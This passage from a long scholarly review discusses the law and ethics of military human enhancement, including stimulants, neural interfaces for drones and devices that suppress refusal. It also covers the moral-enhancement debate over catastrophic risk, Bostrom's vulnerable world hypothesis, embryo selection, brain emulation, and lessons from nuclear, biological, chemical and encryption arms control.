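The pill could still become part of a method of warfare. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner would require a review if an enhancement became an integral part of how an army attacks. An air force changes its tactics when it plans thirty-hour bombing missions around the tablets, but not when it lets a tired pilot take one on the way home. Its lawyers should ask whether pilots on such missions can still recognise civilians.

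In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers on a training exercise near Kandahar, Afghanistan, killing four of them. Lawyers for the pilot and his colleague argued that amphetamines supplied by the Air Force had impaired their judgement, but the Air Force found the pilot who dropped the bomb guilty of dereliction of duty. If the lawyers were right, the military shared responsibility for the mistake, but the pilot would not count as a weapon whether or not the drugs had impaired him.

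Lin and colleagues imagine a more extreme drug that makes soldiers vicious and indiscriminate. An army that issued it would almost certainly break the law, because the soldiers could not distinguish fighters from children. That would be so even if the soldiers were not classified as weapons, because a drug with that effect would be part of an illegal way of fighting.

### A soldier who steers drones through an implant

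The armed drone is a weapon, and most scholars would treat the interface that controls it as part of a means of warfare. They disagree about the soldier. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner apply the term "means of warfare" to the interface and the drones. Chircop and Liivoja think a soldier with implanted electrodes becomes a component of the means of warfare, because he is difficult to separate from the rest of the system.

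Koecke agrees with Chircop and Liivoja on this point. An enemy can fire a captured rifle at its former owner, but cannot use the drone system without the operator's brain. The soldier is therefore both a means of warfare and a combatant, a legal status that entitles him to fight and to be treated as a prisoner of war if captured. The argument is a little too broad, since by the same reasoning the owner of a rifle with a fingerprint lock would also be a means of warfare. But including the soldier has a practical advantage, because the review must then cover how tired or distracted operators perform as well as how the electronics do.

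The emphasis on implants may not last. If DARPA's non-surgical approach succeeds, a headset could connect a soldier to a drone as closely as electrodes in the brain. Moulin also notes that interfaces are more varied than the two categories of external sensors and implants, and that some stimulate the brain as well as read it. The degree of control matters more for civilian safety than whether the soldier has had surgery.

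Koecke compares two ways of firing a machine gun on an unmanned vehicle. With an active interface, the soldier looks around through a camera, decides that someone is a lawful target and imagines pressing a button to fire. With a reactive interface, he watches a rapid series of pictures, and the gun fires as soon as his brain responds to a target. This happens 250 to 500 milliseconds after the target appears, before he is aware of seeing it.

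The active interface lets the soldier hesitate. If he sees a man in ordinary clothes firing a rifle, he can wait and notice that the man is shooting at a wolf. With the reactive interface, the gun may fire before he notices this. Koecke does not consider the soldier a mere instrument, because the soldier can disconnect at any time, but the soldier cannot stop a shot he doesn't yet know about.

In a 2017 experiment that Koecke cites, participants tried to select people carrying guns and spare those without. Median error rates were between 5% and 12%, depending on the set-up. Such tests usually show a new picture every 200 to 500 milliseconds, or 120 to 300 a minute. At a 5% error rate per picture, the system would make 6 to 15 mistakes a minute, counting both missed targets and wrong shots. Real targets are harder to judge, because a civilian may carry a gun and a fighter may have put theirs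 down.

No one can unconsciously weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military advantage in a quarter of a second. Koecke concludes that reactive control of weapons is unlawful under Article 36, because the operator lacks meaningful control over each decision to attack. This is convincing for a gun that fires at people, but DARPA's threat warning system used the same kind of brain signal only to raise an alarm, which left the soldier time to think.

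### A soldier whose fear or refusal can be switched off

Reducing a soldier's fear should be considered separately from removing his ability to refuse orders. Fear can make soldiers break the law, for example by shooting at a car because they are too frightened to wait. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner note that fear has long played a part in war crimes and that armed forces are interested in drugs to reduce it. A calmer soldier may make better decisions, and since he can still refuse an order, he is no more a weapon than the pilot on a stimulant.

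A device that prevents refusal is much closer to Chircop and Liivoja's exception. Suppose a commander could press a button that left a soldier alert and skilled but unable to reject an order to shoot prisoners. The soldier would still see, aim and fire, but the decision would be the commander's alone. Under their test, he could be a weapon until the device was switched off, when he would become a lawful soldier again.

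No army is known to have such a device. *Re-constructing and Construing the Warfighter* raises a milder concern, that enhancement could make a soldier "more compliant, less interruptible". A drug that made refusal only somewhat harder would be difficult to classify, since training, fear of punishment and loyalty to friends already make refusal harder. The experiences of some medical patients hint at how such enhancement might feel. According to Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, people with electrodes deep in their brains have reported feeling "like a machine" or an "electric doll", as if their actions were no longer their own.

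Calling this soldier a weapon would bring the device under Article 36, but it could also harm him. On Koecke's reasoning, a soldier reduced to an instrument could lose his status as a combatant, and therefore his protection as a prisoner of war. His own army's mistreatment of him would then weaken his claim to decent treatment by the enemy. It would be better to treat the device as an unlawful means of warfare and the soldier as its first victim.

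The people who disabled his ability to refuse would then be responsible. A government is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so Chatham House argues that a wrongful act caused by an official enhancement programme could put the state in breach of its international obligations. The soldier's own guilt would depend on how much choice he had left, and a court might have to work that out from the device's records, which his army would hold.

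### Consent, hacking and captivity

Consent means less when the person asking for it can also give orders. Lin and colleagues explain that a soldier may be entitled to refuse an enhancement in a formal research project, but that refusing it on deployment is likely to count as disobeying an order. The difference between research and deployment is not always clear. During the Gulf War of 1991, American troops received pyridostigmine bromide to protect them from nerve agent, before regulators had approved it for that use.

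Even genuine volunteers may need protection. Members of special forces are used to taking risks and may accept a dangerous enhancement to stay in their unit. They may also have better reasons than most soldiers to accept one, because a drug too risky for a clerk could be worth taking on a mission likely to kill them without it. Lin and colleagues see a case for different rules for special forces, but worry that special treatment could cause resentment among the troops.

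The effects of a pill wear off, but an implant may stay in a soldier's head after he leaves the army. Someone then has to pay for repairs and decide whether removing the implant is safer than leaving it in. An enhancement might help a reservist in a civilian job or make that job impossible. An army should therefore need a much better reason to use an enhancement it cannot reverse than to give soldiers a pill.

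Connected implants would also give an enemy a new target. Freethink's *Brain-computer interfaces could let soldiers control weapons with their thoughts* lists brain hacking, stolen information and control of behaviour among the risks. If a soldier's implant only reads signals, an attacker could still change the pictures on his screen or the commands that reach a drone he controls. Changing his mood or movements directly would require an implant that also stimulates the brain, so stimulation adds a danger even if the soldier's own commanders never misuse it.

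After capture, a soldier's enhancement may become an excuse for mistreating them. Shereshevsky compares this to a dispute in 1899, when states banned bullets that expand inside the body. Britain objected that "savage" opponents kept advancing after ordinary bullets had hit them. A Russian delegate, Arthur Raffalovich, replied that all enemies deserved the same treatment. An army might make the British argument about enhanced soldiers who feel less pain.

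According to Shereshevsky, Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner argue that keeping a prisoner awake would probably not be inhuman treatment if an enhancement had reduced his need for sleep. Shereshevsky disagrees and favors a "one-directional" rule, under which a captor may take an enhancement into account to treat a prisoner better, but never to treat him more harshly. This rule is safer because captors will rarely know exactly what the enemy's doctors did, and an interrogator has an incentive to overestimate what a prisoner can bear.

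The rule would also help a prisoner who becomes ill without his drugs, a case that Opinio Juris' *New Technologies Symposium* (2019) discusses. Captors must give prisoners the medical care their health requires, which should include treatment for withdrawal, but they need not maintain the enhancement. An implant is a harder case, because a captor may genuinely fear that it transmits information, but removing it could injure the prisoner for the captor's benefit.

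### Proposed limits

Article 36 binds the states that joined the protocol, but each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The review also protects the soldier poorly, because it is mainly about the people he attacks. A weapon could be lawful to use against the enemy and still ruin its operator's health. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner therefore also turn to human rights law, including the rights to bodily integrity, privacy and freedom of thought.

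In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which UNESCO calls the first global instrument to set standards in the field. According to UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025), it promotes freedom of thought, meaning people's control over their own minds and bodies, and asks developers, researchers and users to be accountable for their actions. It also advises governments to set up legal and ethical frameworks to monitor the technology.

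A device that switched off a soldier's ability to refuse would be hard to reconcile with freedom of thought in this sense. But the recommendation is not legally binding, so a defence ministry could ignore it without breaking a treaty. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* describes it as addressed to member states, research organisations and companies, among others. In March 2026 the UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) listed military and security use among the risks of misuse, alongside surveillance and coercion. The recommendation is most likely to affect soldiers if governments write its principles into law without exempting the armed forces.

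Scientists could also set limits earlier, but many may not see their work as military. Taylor-Green, a researcher quoted in Computer Weekly, reviewed the literature on thought-controlled drones and found that most papers declared no military funding and described no use as a weapon. The review also found that the same research could help severely paralysed patients or be used to make a "neuroweapon", so a general ban would take a promising technology away from patients.

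Koecke's distinction would let states set a narrower limit, forbidding weapons that fire on a signal from the brain before the operator is aware of it. This would still allow artificial limbs, wheelchairs and even consciously controlled drones. But it would be as difficult to enforce as a ban on autonomous weapons, because the same headset could have both permitted and forbidden uses, depending on its software.

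## Enhanced intelligence and the power of a few to destroy

Armies choose which soldiers to enhance and keep them under command. But if a drug, implant or genetic technique made people much cleverer, civilians would want it too, and a few of them might use their new abilities to kill huge numbers of people. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that this danger makes moral enhancement urgent, by which they mean strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice with drugs or genetic changes as well as education. They defended the argument against its best-known critic, the philosopher John Harris, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013).

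*The turn for ultimate harm* (2011) uses the term "ultimate harm" for the worst outcome it considers, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth permanently impossible. Human extinction alone might not qualify if other animals could still live well.

### Why harming is easier than helping

The argument has five steps.

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Science gives ever smaller groups, and eventually individuals, the means to harm millions of people. Cognitive enhancement would speed science up.
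3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to use those means unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals enough, or is likely to be able to soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until effective moral enhancement exists.

To defend the first step, Persson and Savulescu point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get a chance to save as many, because that requires a threat to many lives that they are in a position to stop. People in rich countries can save lives by giving to charity, perhaps more than 1,000 over a lifetime. Persson and Savulescu reply that donors can do this only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built effective charities. They argue that a fair comparison would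 be with equally efficient agencies that killed people for a fee.

Harris offered the eradication of smallpox as a counterexample, since a permanent cure keeps saving lives. Persson and Savulescu replied that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century and that eradicating it took ten years of work in every country. A deliberate epidemic could kill as many people much sooner. A vaccine also protects against only one disease, and an attacker can choose another. They compared a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card.

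They also claim that killing someone does more harm than saving her does good, because a killer takes away her whole future while a rescuer supplies only one of the countless conditions for it. This is less convincing, because they define a benefit as making someone better off than she would have been without the action. By that definition, a woman pulled from a river gains the same future that a murderer would have taken from her. Their argument is stronger when applied to all life on Earth. One person might end it permanently, but nobody can guarantee its survival, because a rescuer who stops one attack may have to stop another.

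### How the risk grows with the number of people

Persson and Savulescu expect that "perhaps millions" of people will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Suppose n people can each cause ultimate harm, independently of one another and with the same yearly probability p. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is (1 − p)^n, so the yearly risk is

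1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses an invented p of one in a million.

| People able to cause ultimate harm | Risk in one year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Practically certain |

Moral enhancement would lower p, but to make a million capable people as safe as a thousand, it would have to lower it a thousandfold, to one in a billion. Persson and Savulescu cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that wars in the twentieth century killed 100 million people but would have killed two billion at the rate typical of tribal societies. If p fell by the same factor of 20, the yearly risk with a million capable people would still be about 5%.

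The treatment would also have to reach nearly everyone. If it worked perfectly on 900,000 of the million and the rest refused it, the risk would still be 9.5% a year. The risk would not fall at all if all the dangerous people refused.

The calculation gives a different answer if people do not act independently, as when members of a cult plan together. If the million people belonged to 10,000 groups of 100, and each group had a one-in-a-million chance per year of acting together, the yearly risk would be 1%. Imitation could increase the risk, because one spectacular attempt might inspire others and raise p for everyone.

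The probabilities may also depend on whether any small group can cause ultimate harm, which nobody knows yet. Suppose there is a 90% chance that none can, however clever its members are. The yearly risk from a million people is then about 6% instead of 63%, and the total risk cannot exceed 10% however many years pass. There are reasons to take this possibility seriously. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. Persson and Savulescu sometimes slip from ultimate harm to lesser disasters, such as a terrorist attack on 20 very large cities, which would leave most of humanity alive.

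Better defences would also reduce p, since p combines the chance that someone tries with the chance that the attempt succeeds. For a million people, defences that stopped 99 out of 100 attempts would cut the yearly risk from 63% to about 1%. If science made ten times as many people dangerous but made each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed, the risk would barely change. Persson and Savulescu doubt that defences can keep up, because harming is easier than protecting. But nearly all cognitively enhanced people would be on the defenders' side, and the argument needs a reason to think their numbers would not make up for the harder job.

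It is also unclear how much cognitive enhancement would speed up science. The drugs now available do little for healthy, rested people, as trials of modafinil found. AI may give people dangerous abilities sooner, although the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear advantage for those who had AI help.

### Freedom and delayed cures

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2011) objects that enormous harm can come from accidents and negligence, as at Chernobyl, as well as from wicked people. He adds that making people kinder might not make them more careful. Persson and Savulescu agree, and claim only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient.

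Harris is more concerned about freedom. He thinks people are free because they can know what is right and still fail to do it, as they often do. A drug that made wrongdoing impossible would remove that choice, whereas laws and moral arguments only give people reasons to choose well.

Persson and Savulescu answer that the drug would not reduce freedom, whether or not our choices are fully determined. If our choices are fully determined and we are free anyway, the drug just makes us do what we think is right more often. If we are free only because our choices are not fully determined, the drug cannot fully determine them either. An honest person who finds a bribe unthinkable is no less free than someone who is tempted by it, and neither is a person who became honest through treatment.

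This is a good answer for people who choose the treatment, but not for people forced to take it. The 2008 paper supported compulsory moral enhancement if it became possible, as Fenton noted in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010). A government with that power would also decide which attitudes counted as moral. Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, argues that any biomedical technology for shaping people's behaviour is much more likely to do harm than good in practice. A ruler who wanted obedient soldiers would have an obvious reason to use it.

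Making people act on their beliefs more reliably is also dangerous when the beliefs are bad. A terrorist who thinks mass murder is his duty, but can't bring himself to commit it, is less dangerous than one with a stronger will. Persson and Savulescu would need to increase his sympathy for strangers as well as his determination. They recognise part of this problem, since they think humans evolved a sense of justice that applies mainly within their own group. But no known drug reliably widens sympathy without changing anything else. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* finds the debate too speculative for this reason, and recommends discussing realistic treatments for moral pathologies instead of plans to improve all of humanity.

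Harris thinks better reasoning could do much to improve moral behavior. He cites racism, which he believes education has already confined to a virulent minority. Persson and Savulescu reply that knowing racism is false does not remove every hostile reaction, and cite the violence in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Since Harris accepts that people often fail to do what they know is right, he has to explain how more knowledge would solve that problem.

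His objection about delay is more practical. If society holds back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, it may also delay cures for diseases that kill millions. Whether to wait depends on how much going ahead would add to the risk of extinction, a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year and enhanced scientists could cure it five years sooner. Waiting would result in five million more deaths. But if going ahead added 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the expected toll would be eight million deaths in a world of eight billion people, before counting future generations.

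Persson and Savulescu deny that they want to wait. They say that they called scientific progress worse only "in one respect", and that society should pursue both kinds of enhancement at once. They are partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because they also wrote in the 2008 paper that there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future. In *The turn for ultimate harm* they went further, speculating that technological development since about the mid-twentieth century had been for the worse overall, as long as people cannot handle its most destructive products responsibly. They still do not conclude that research should stop, because moral enhancement depends on it.

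### The cost of not enhancing

Fenton argues that this dependence creates a dilemma. Continued research may give a murderous minority better weapons, but stopping it would also stop the search for moral enhancement. She thinks the way out is to recognise how much people stand to gain from science.

The 2008 paper compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton objects that the prize is small only for people who already live well. Someone with a disabling disease or failing crops could gain enormously. Enhancement can also benefit people who don't receive it, such as when a cleverer researcher discovers a medicine that everyone can use.

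Fenton adds that refusing enhancement could itself threaten human survival. Her example is climate change, which more capable scientists, economists and politicians might help to solve. She goes too far in claiming that without enhancement people will "almost certainly not" find a solution. The example also partly supports her opponents, because much of the difficulty is persuading people to make sacrifices for strangers and future generations, and stronger altruism would help with that.

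Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023), argue that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay the development of moral enhancement. They propose giving cognitive enhancement first, under regulation, to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once safe and effective moral enhancement existed, other people could have cognitive enhancement only if they accepted moral enhancement too.

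In the calculation above, this keeps n low while researchers look for a way to reduce p. The plan usefully specifies who should go first. But the favoured researchers would also be learning how to control other people's behaviour, and an interest in moral enhancement does not make someone trustworthy. One country's entry requirement also could not stop people from buying cognitive enhancement abroad. A government that feared falling behind its rivals might drop the requirement for its own weapons scientists, who are among the people it would most need to cover.

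### Can anyone become cleverer without becoming better?

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2015), question the distinction between cognitive and moral enhancement, on which the argument rests. They say that cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which includes wisdom as well as knowledge. In one of their examples, Derek memorises so many sports statistics that he neglects his friends and can no longer make everyday decisions. He has gained knowledge, but he is not flourishing cognitively. Philosophers commonly hold that a wise person cannot be wicked, so making people wiser would also make them morally better.

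They make the converse argument about emotions. Persson and Savulescu want people to feel the right amount of gratitude, anger and guilt. But many philosophers think such emotions are at least partly judgements. Being angry with someone, for example, partly means believing that he has done wrong. If so, improving people's emotions must involve improving their thinking.

The argument refutes the view that intelligence and morality are entirely separate, but it gives little reassurance about someone who wants to build a weapon. A chemist who takes a drug that improves his memory may become no wiser. Carter and Gordon could deny that the drug had fully enhanced him, but he would be just as dangerous. They accept that cognitive enhancement does not guarantee moral enhancement, so Persson and Savulescu can restate their warning in terms of particular abilities, such as memory and concentration.

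Carter and Gordon's practical advice is more useful than their definitions. They would ask how well an enhancement works, whether it makes people treat each other better or worse, and whether it increases the risk that someone will create or use destructive technology. They would ask this instead of whether the enhancement is cognitive or moral. By these criteria, a pill that keeps a nurse alert on a night shift raises little concern, but one that let any chemistry student do the work of a leading weapons scientist would raise a great deal.

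### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom gave a similar warning that does not depend on enhancement. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large industry. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made one from ordinary materials, cities could hardly have survived, because some people would have used it.

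He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Devastation on this scale is far short of ultimate harm, so the hypothesis could be true even if no small group can end life on Earth.

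Bostrom agrees with Persson and Savulescu that a large population will include a few people willing to cause mass destruction. He doubts that changing people's motives could make that group small enough, and instead considers preventive policing that could stop almost anyone. In an extreme version, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects suspicious behaviour. Bostrom presents this as an example of what safety might require, and recognises that a tyrant could abuse it.

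The policing would have to be almost perfect. With a million capable people and the same odds as before, police who stopped 99% of attempts would still leave a 63% risk of devastation over a century. They would also need to avoid accusing too many innocent people. If they wrongly flagged 0.1% of the million each year, they would flag about 1,000 innocent people for every real attacker.

Bostrom's other answer is global governance, because domestic policing does not protect a country from attackers who prepare abroad or from other governments. A new technology might also reward whichever state struck first, and better domestic policing would not remove the temptation to strike.

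Moral enhancement and mass surveillance carry the same political risk, since both give someone great power over everyone else. Surveillance is closer to being possible, because cameras already exist and nobody knows how to make a would-be mass murderer care about strangers. This makes surveillance both a more realistic defence and a more immediate threat to freedom. It is also somewhat easier to reverse, at least if the people under it can still vote out the government that runs it.

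### Selecting embryos for intelligence

Drugs may never raise intelligence much, but genetic selection could in principle have larger effects. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce several embryos, and a laboratory can use each embryo's DNA to estimate how the resulting adult might score on an intelligence test. The couple can then choose the embryo with the highest predicted score.

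Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that scientists could predict differences between siblings with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points.

| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for five generations | Less than 65 |

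The gain grows slowly because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds only about seven points. The much larger figure for five generations depends on growing eggs and sperm from embryos' stem cells, so that a laboratory could breed several generations without anyone being born in between. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but as far as is publicly known, they have not done the same with people.

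Later work has been less encouraging about what selection can do now. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the predictions then available. They also found that in large families with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. Predictions have since improved, and companies have begun to sell them. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the American company Heliospect Genomics claimed an average gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. This is the company's own estimate, and any children born after such a choice are still too young for it to be tested properly.

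Even a small average gain in IQ could make very high IQs considerably more common. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 10 points, about one in 100 would exceed that level, a sevenfold increase. A gain of 2.5 points would make such people about 1.7 times as common. Enhancement could in this way increase the number of people able to cause mass destruction, the group at issue in Persson and Savulescu's argument, although most of the additional scientists would presumably want to cure diseases or stop attacks.

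Embryo selection would make a very poor weapon. A government that began today would wait at least twenty years for its first adult scientists, and they might refuse to work for it. Defenders would also have those twenty years to prepare. Embryo selection would most likely affect the danger by gradually increasing the number of capable people, long after AI had changed the problem in other ways.

### Minds that can be copied

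A brain emulation could work for its owner from the day it first ran, but the technology is still very distant. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. Besides a map, a working simulation would need to reproduce how the cells respond and how their connections change with learning.

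In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argue that the risks of emulation depend largely on computer security. An emulation is a set of files, so a thief who broke into a laboratory could in principle copy an expert's mind. He would need computers to run the copy, but could steal time on those too. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers. They expect it to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal, since a skilled hacker could multiply his workforce using other people's machines.

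Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow. The first emulations would then be few and expensive, giving society time to adapt. If emulation came after computers were fast and cheap, whoever had the first working emulation might run thousands of copies almost at once. Rivals could have reason to attack before that happened, much as they might attack an AI project. Computers have become much more powerful since 2013, so the early, gradual arrival they preferred is now less likely.

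Computer security also affects whether scientists should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research because it would keep one group from gaining a monopoly. But if computers can't be made secure, openness could help attackers more than it helps everyone else. AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to release a model's weights.

A mind that can be copied is easier to use as a weapon, because its owner needs to find only one willing person. Suppose one expert in a thousand would help build a weapon of mass destruction. A group that needed 50 such experts would ordinarily have to approach about 50,000, and any of the others might call the police. With emulation, the group could persuade or deceive one expert and make 49 copies of him. The copies would share his skills and, at first, his loyalties.

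An emulation's owner could also get around a refusal by deleting the copy that refused, restarting an earlier one and rephrasing the order until a copy obeyed. An enhanced soldier who refused an order, by contrast, would remember it and could tell a lawyer. The owner could store willing copies until he needed them and run them faster than a human brain. The stored copies would have many of the advantages of a missile stockpile, but each would be a mind that might suffer and might have as strong a claim to rights as the person it came from.

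Copying minds also changes the risk, because copies of one person will tend to make the same decision. A million copies of a peaceful person are therefore not a million independent chances of disaster, but a million copies of a murderer are much more dangerous than one, since they can divide the work and none needs persuading. The number of minds would then matter less than who was copied and who controlled the computers.

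## What nuclear, chemical and biological arms control shows

Since 1945, governments have tried to stop several dangerous technologies from becoming weapons without giving up their peaceful uses. The scarcity of nuclear materials helped them limit nuclear weapons. Scarcity helped much less with germs, which multiply, and not at all with encryption software, which anyone can copy.

### The Baruch Plan and nuclear safeguards

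In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mining. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

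Baruch's plan was based on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which argued that inspection alone would fail. If countries owned their own plants, inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. But if only an international authority could own such plants, any plant owned by a country would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before the two countries discussed controls, and the Baruch Plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics among the causes. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A similar plan for AI would probably fail for the same reason if it preserved one country's lead.

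The later system, set up under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, required less of countries. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, but may still produce nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check each plant's records against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved nuclear material between visits. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament.

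In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly responsible, but American alliances also gave countries such as West Germany less reason to build a bomb. The treaty has also failed in some cases. Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991, partly because inspectors normally visited only the sites it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

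### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspection body. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, believing that such weapons added little to its nuclear arsenal.

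The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible.

Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive, although their hosts explained it as peaceful. President Yeltsin admitted the programme the following year. The visits suggest that inspections can work even in biology, but an insider had told these inspectors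 where to look.

Negotiators spent the late 1990s drafting an inspection system for the treaty. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

### The chemical treaty and its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under supervision. The treaty divides chemicals into three lists and sets the strictest rules for those with the fewest peaceful uses. Inspectors also make routine visits to ordinary chemical plants. A member can demand a "challenge" inspection of almost any site in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

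The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in July 2023, though undeclared stocks may remain. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had carried out further chemical attacks, some of them with chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's three lists because people use it to purify water. Most countries complied with the treaty, but Syria's government, which was fighting for survival and had Russia to protect it in the Security Council, did not.

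### The attempt to restrict encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government classed it as a munition because its users had been almost entirely armies and spies. By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and private citizens wanted it too.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001), the State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days and could have tried every 40-bit key in under a minute.

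The US government enforced its export rules on cryptography through licences and criminal penalties, but had no practical way to stop a download. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* (2015) describes how an engineer, Phil Karn, asked in 1994 whether he could export a book on cryptography. The State Department said he could send the printed book abroad, but not a disk containing the same computer code. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, spent three years under investigation because foreigners had obtained copies, even though the program had been uploaded only to American sites.

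Americans could use any encryption within the United States. But many companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, so the export limits also affected what they sold to Americans, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains.

Foreign companies sold the strong encryption that American export controls restricted. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries, and at least 167 of the products had strong encryption. One example is Brokat, a German company that won half the European market for internet banking software by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get from Netscape or Microsoft. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group, paid for part of the research. The count also does not show how many people used the products. A 1996 government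 study had found that American software still dominated world markets, so the controls may have slowed the spread of strong encryption for some years.

The government relaxed its export rules in stages. In 1996 it allowed exports of 56-bit products if the manufacturer promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. A federal appeals court ruled in May 1999 that the export rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, and by January 2000 companies could sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a technical review. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the short keys that the old rules had required.

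### Why some technologies resist inspection

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe propose that two variables explain why states manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. They sorted 24 military technologies into four groups.

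| | Military use is easy to recognise | Military use is hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Used almost everywhere** | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. A nuclear plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. In 1967, West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage, but it could still accept them because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

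Inspections reveal more when a technology is widely used. An inspector counting battleships at a shipyard may also learn about other naval vessels. But battleships are easy to recognise, so governments could rely on their own intelligence and keep inspectors out.

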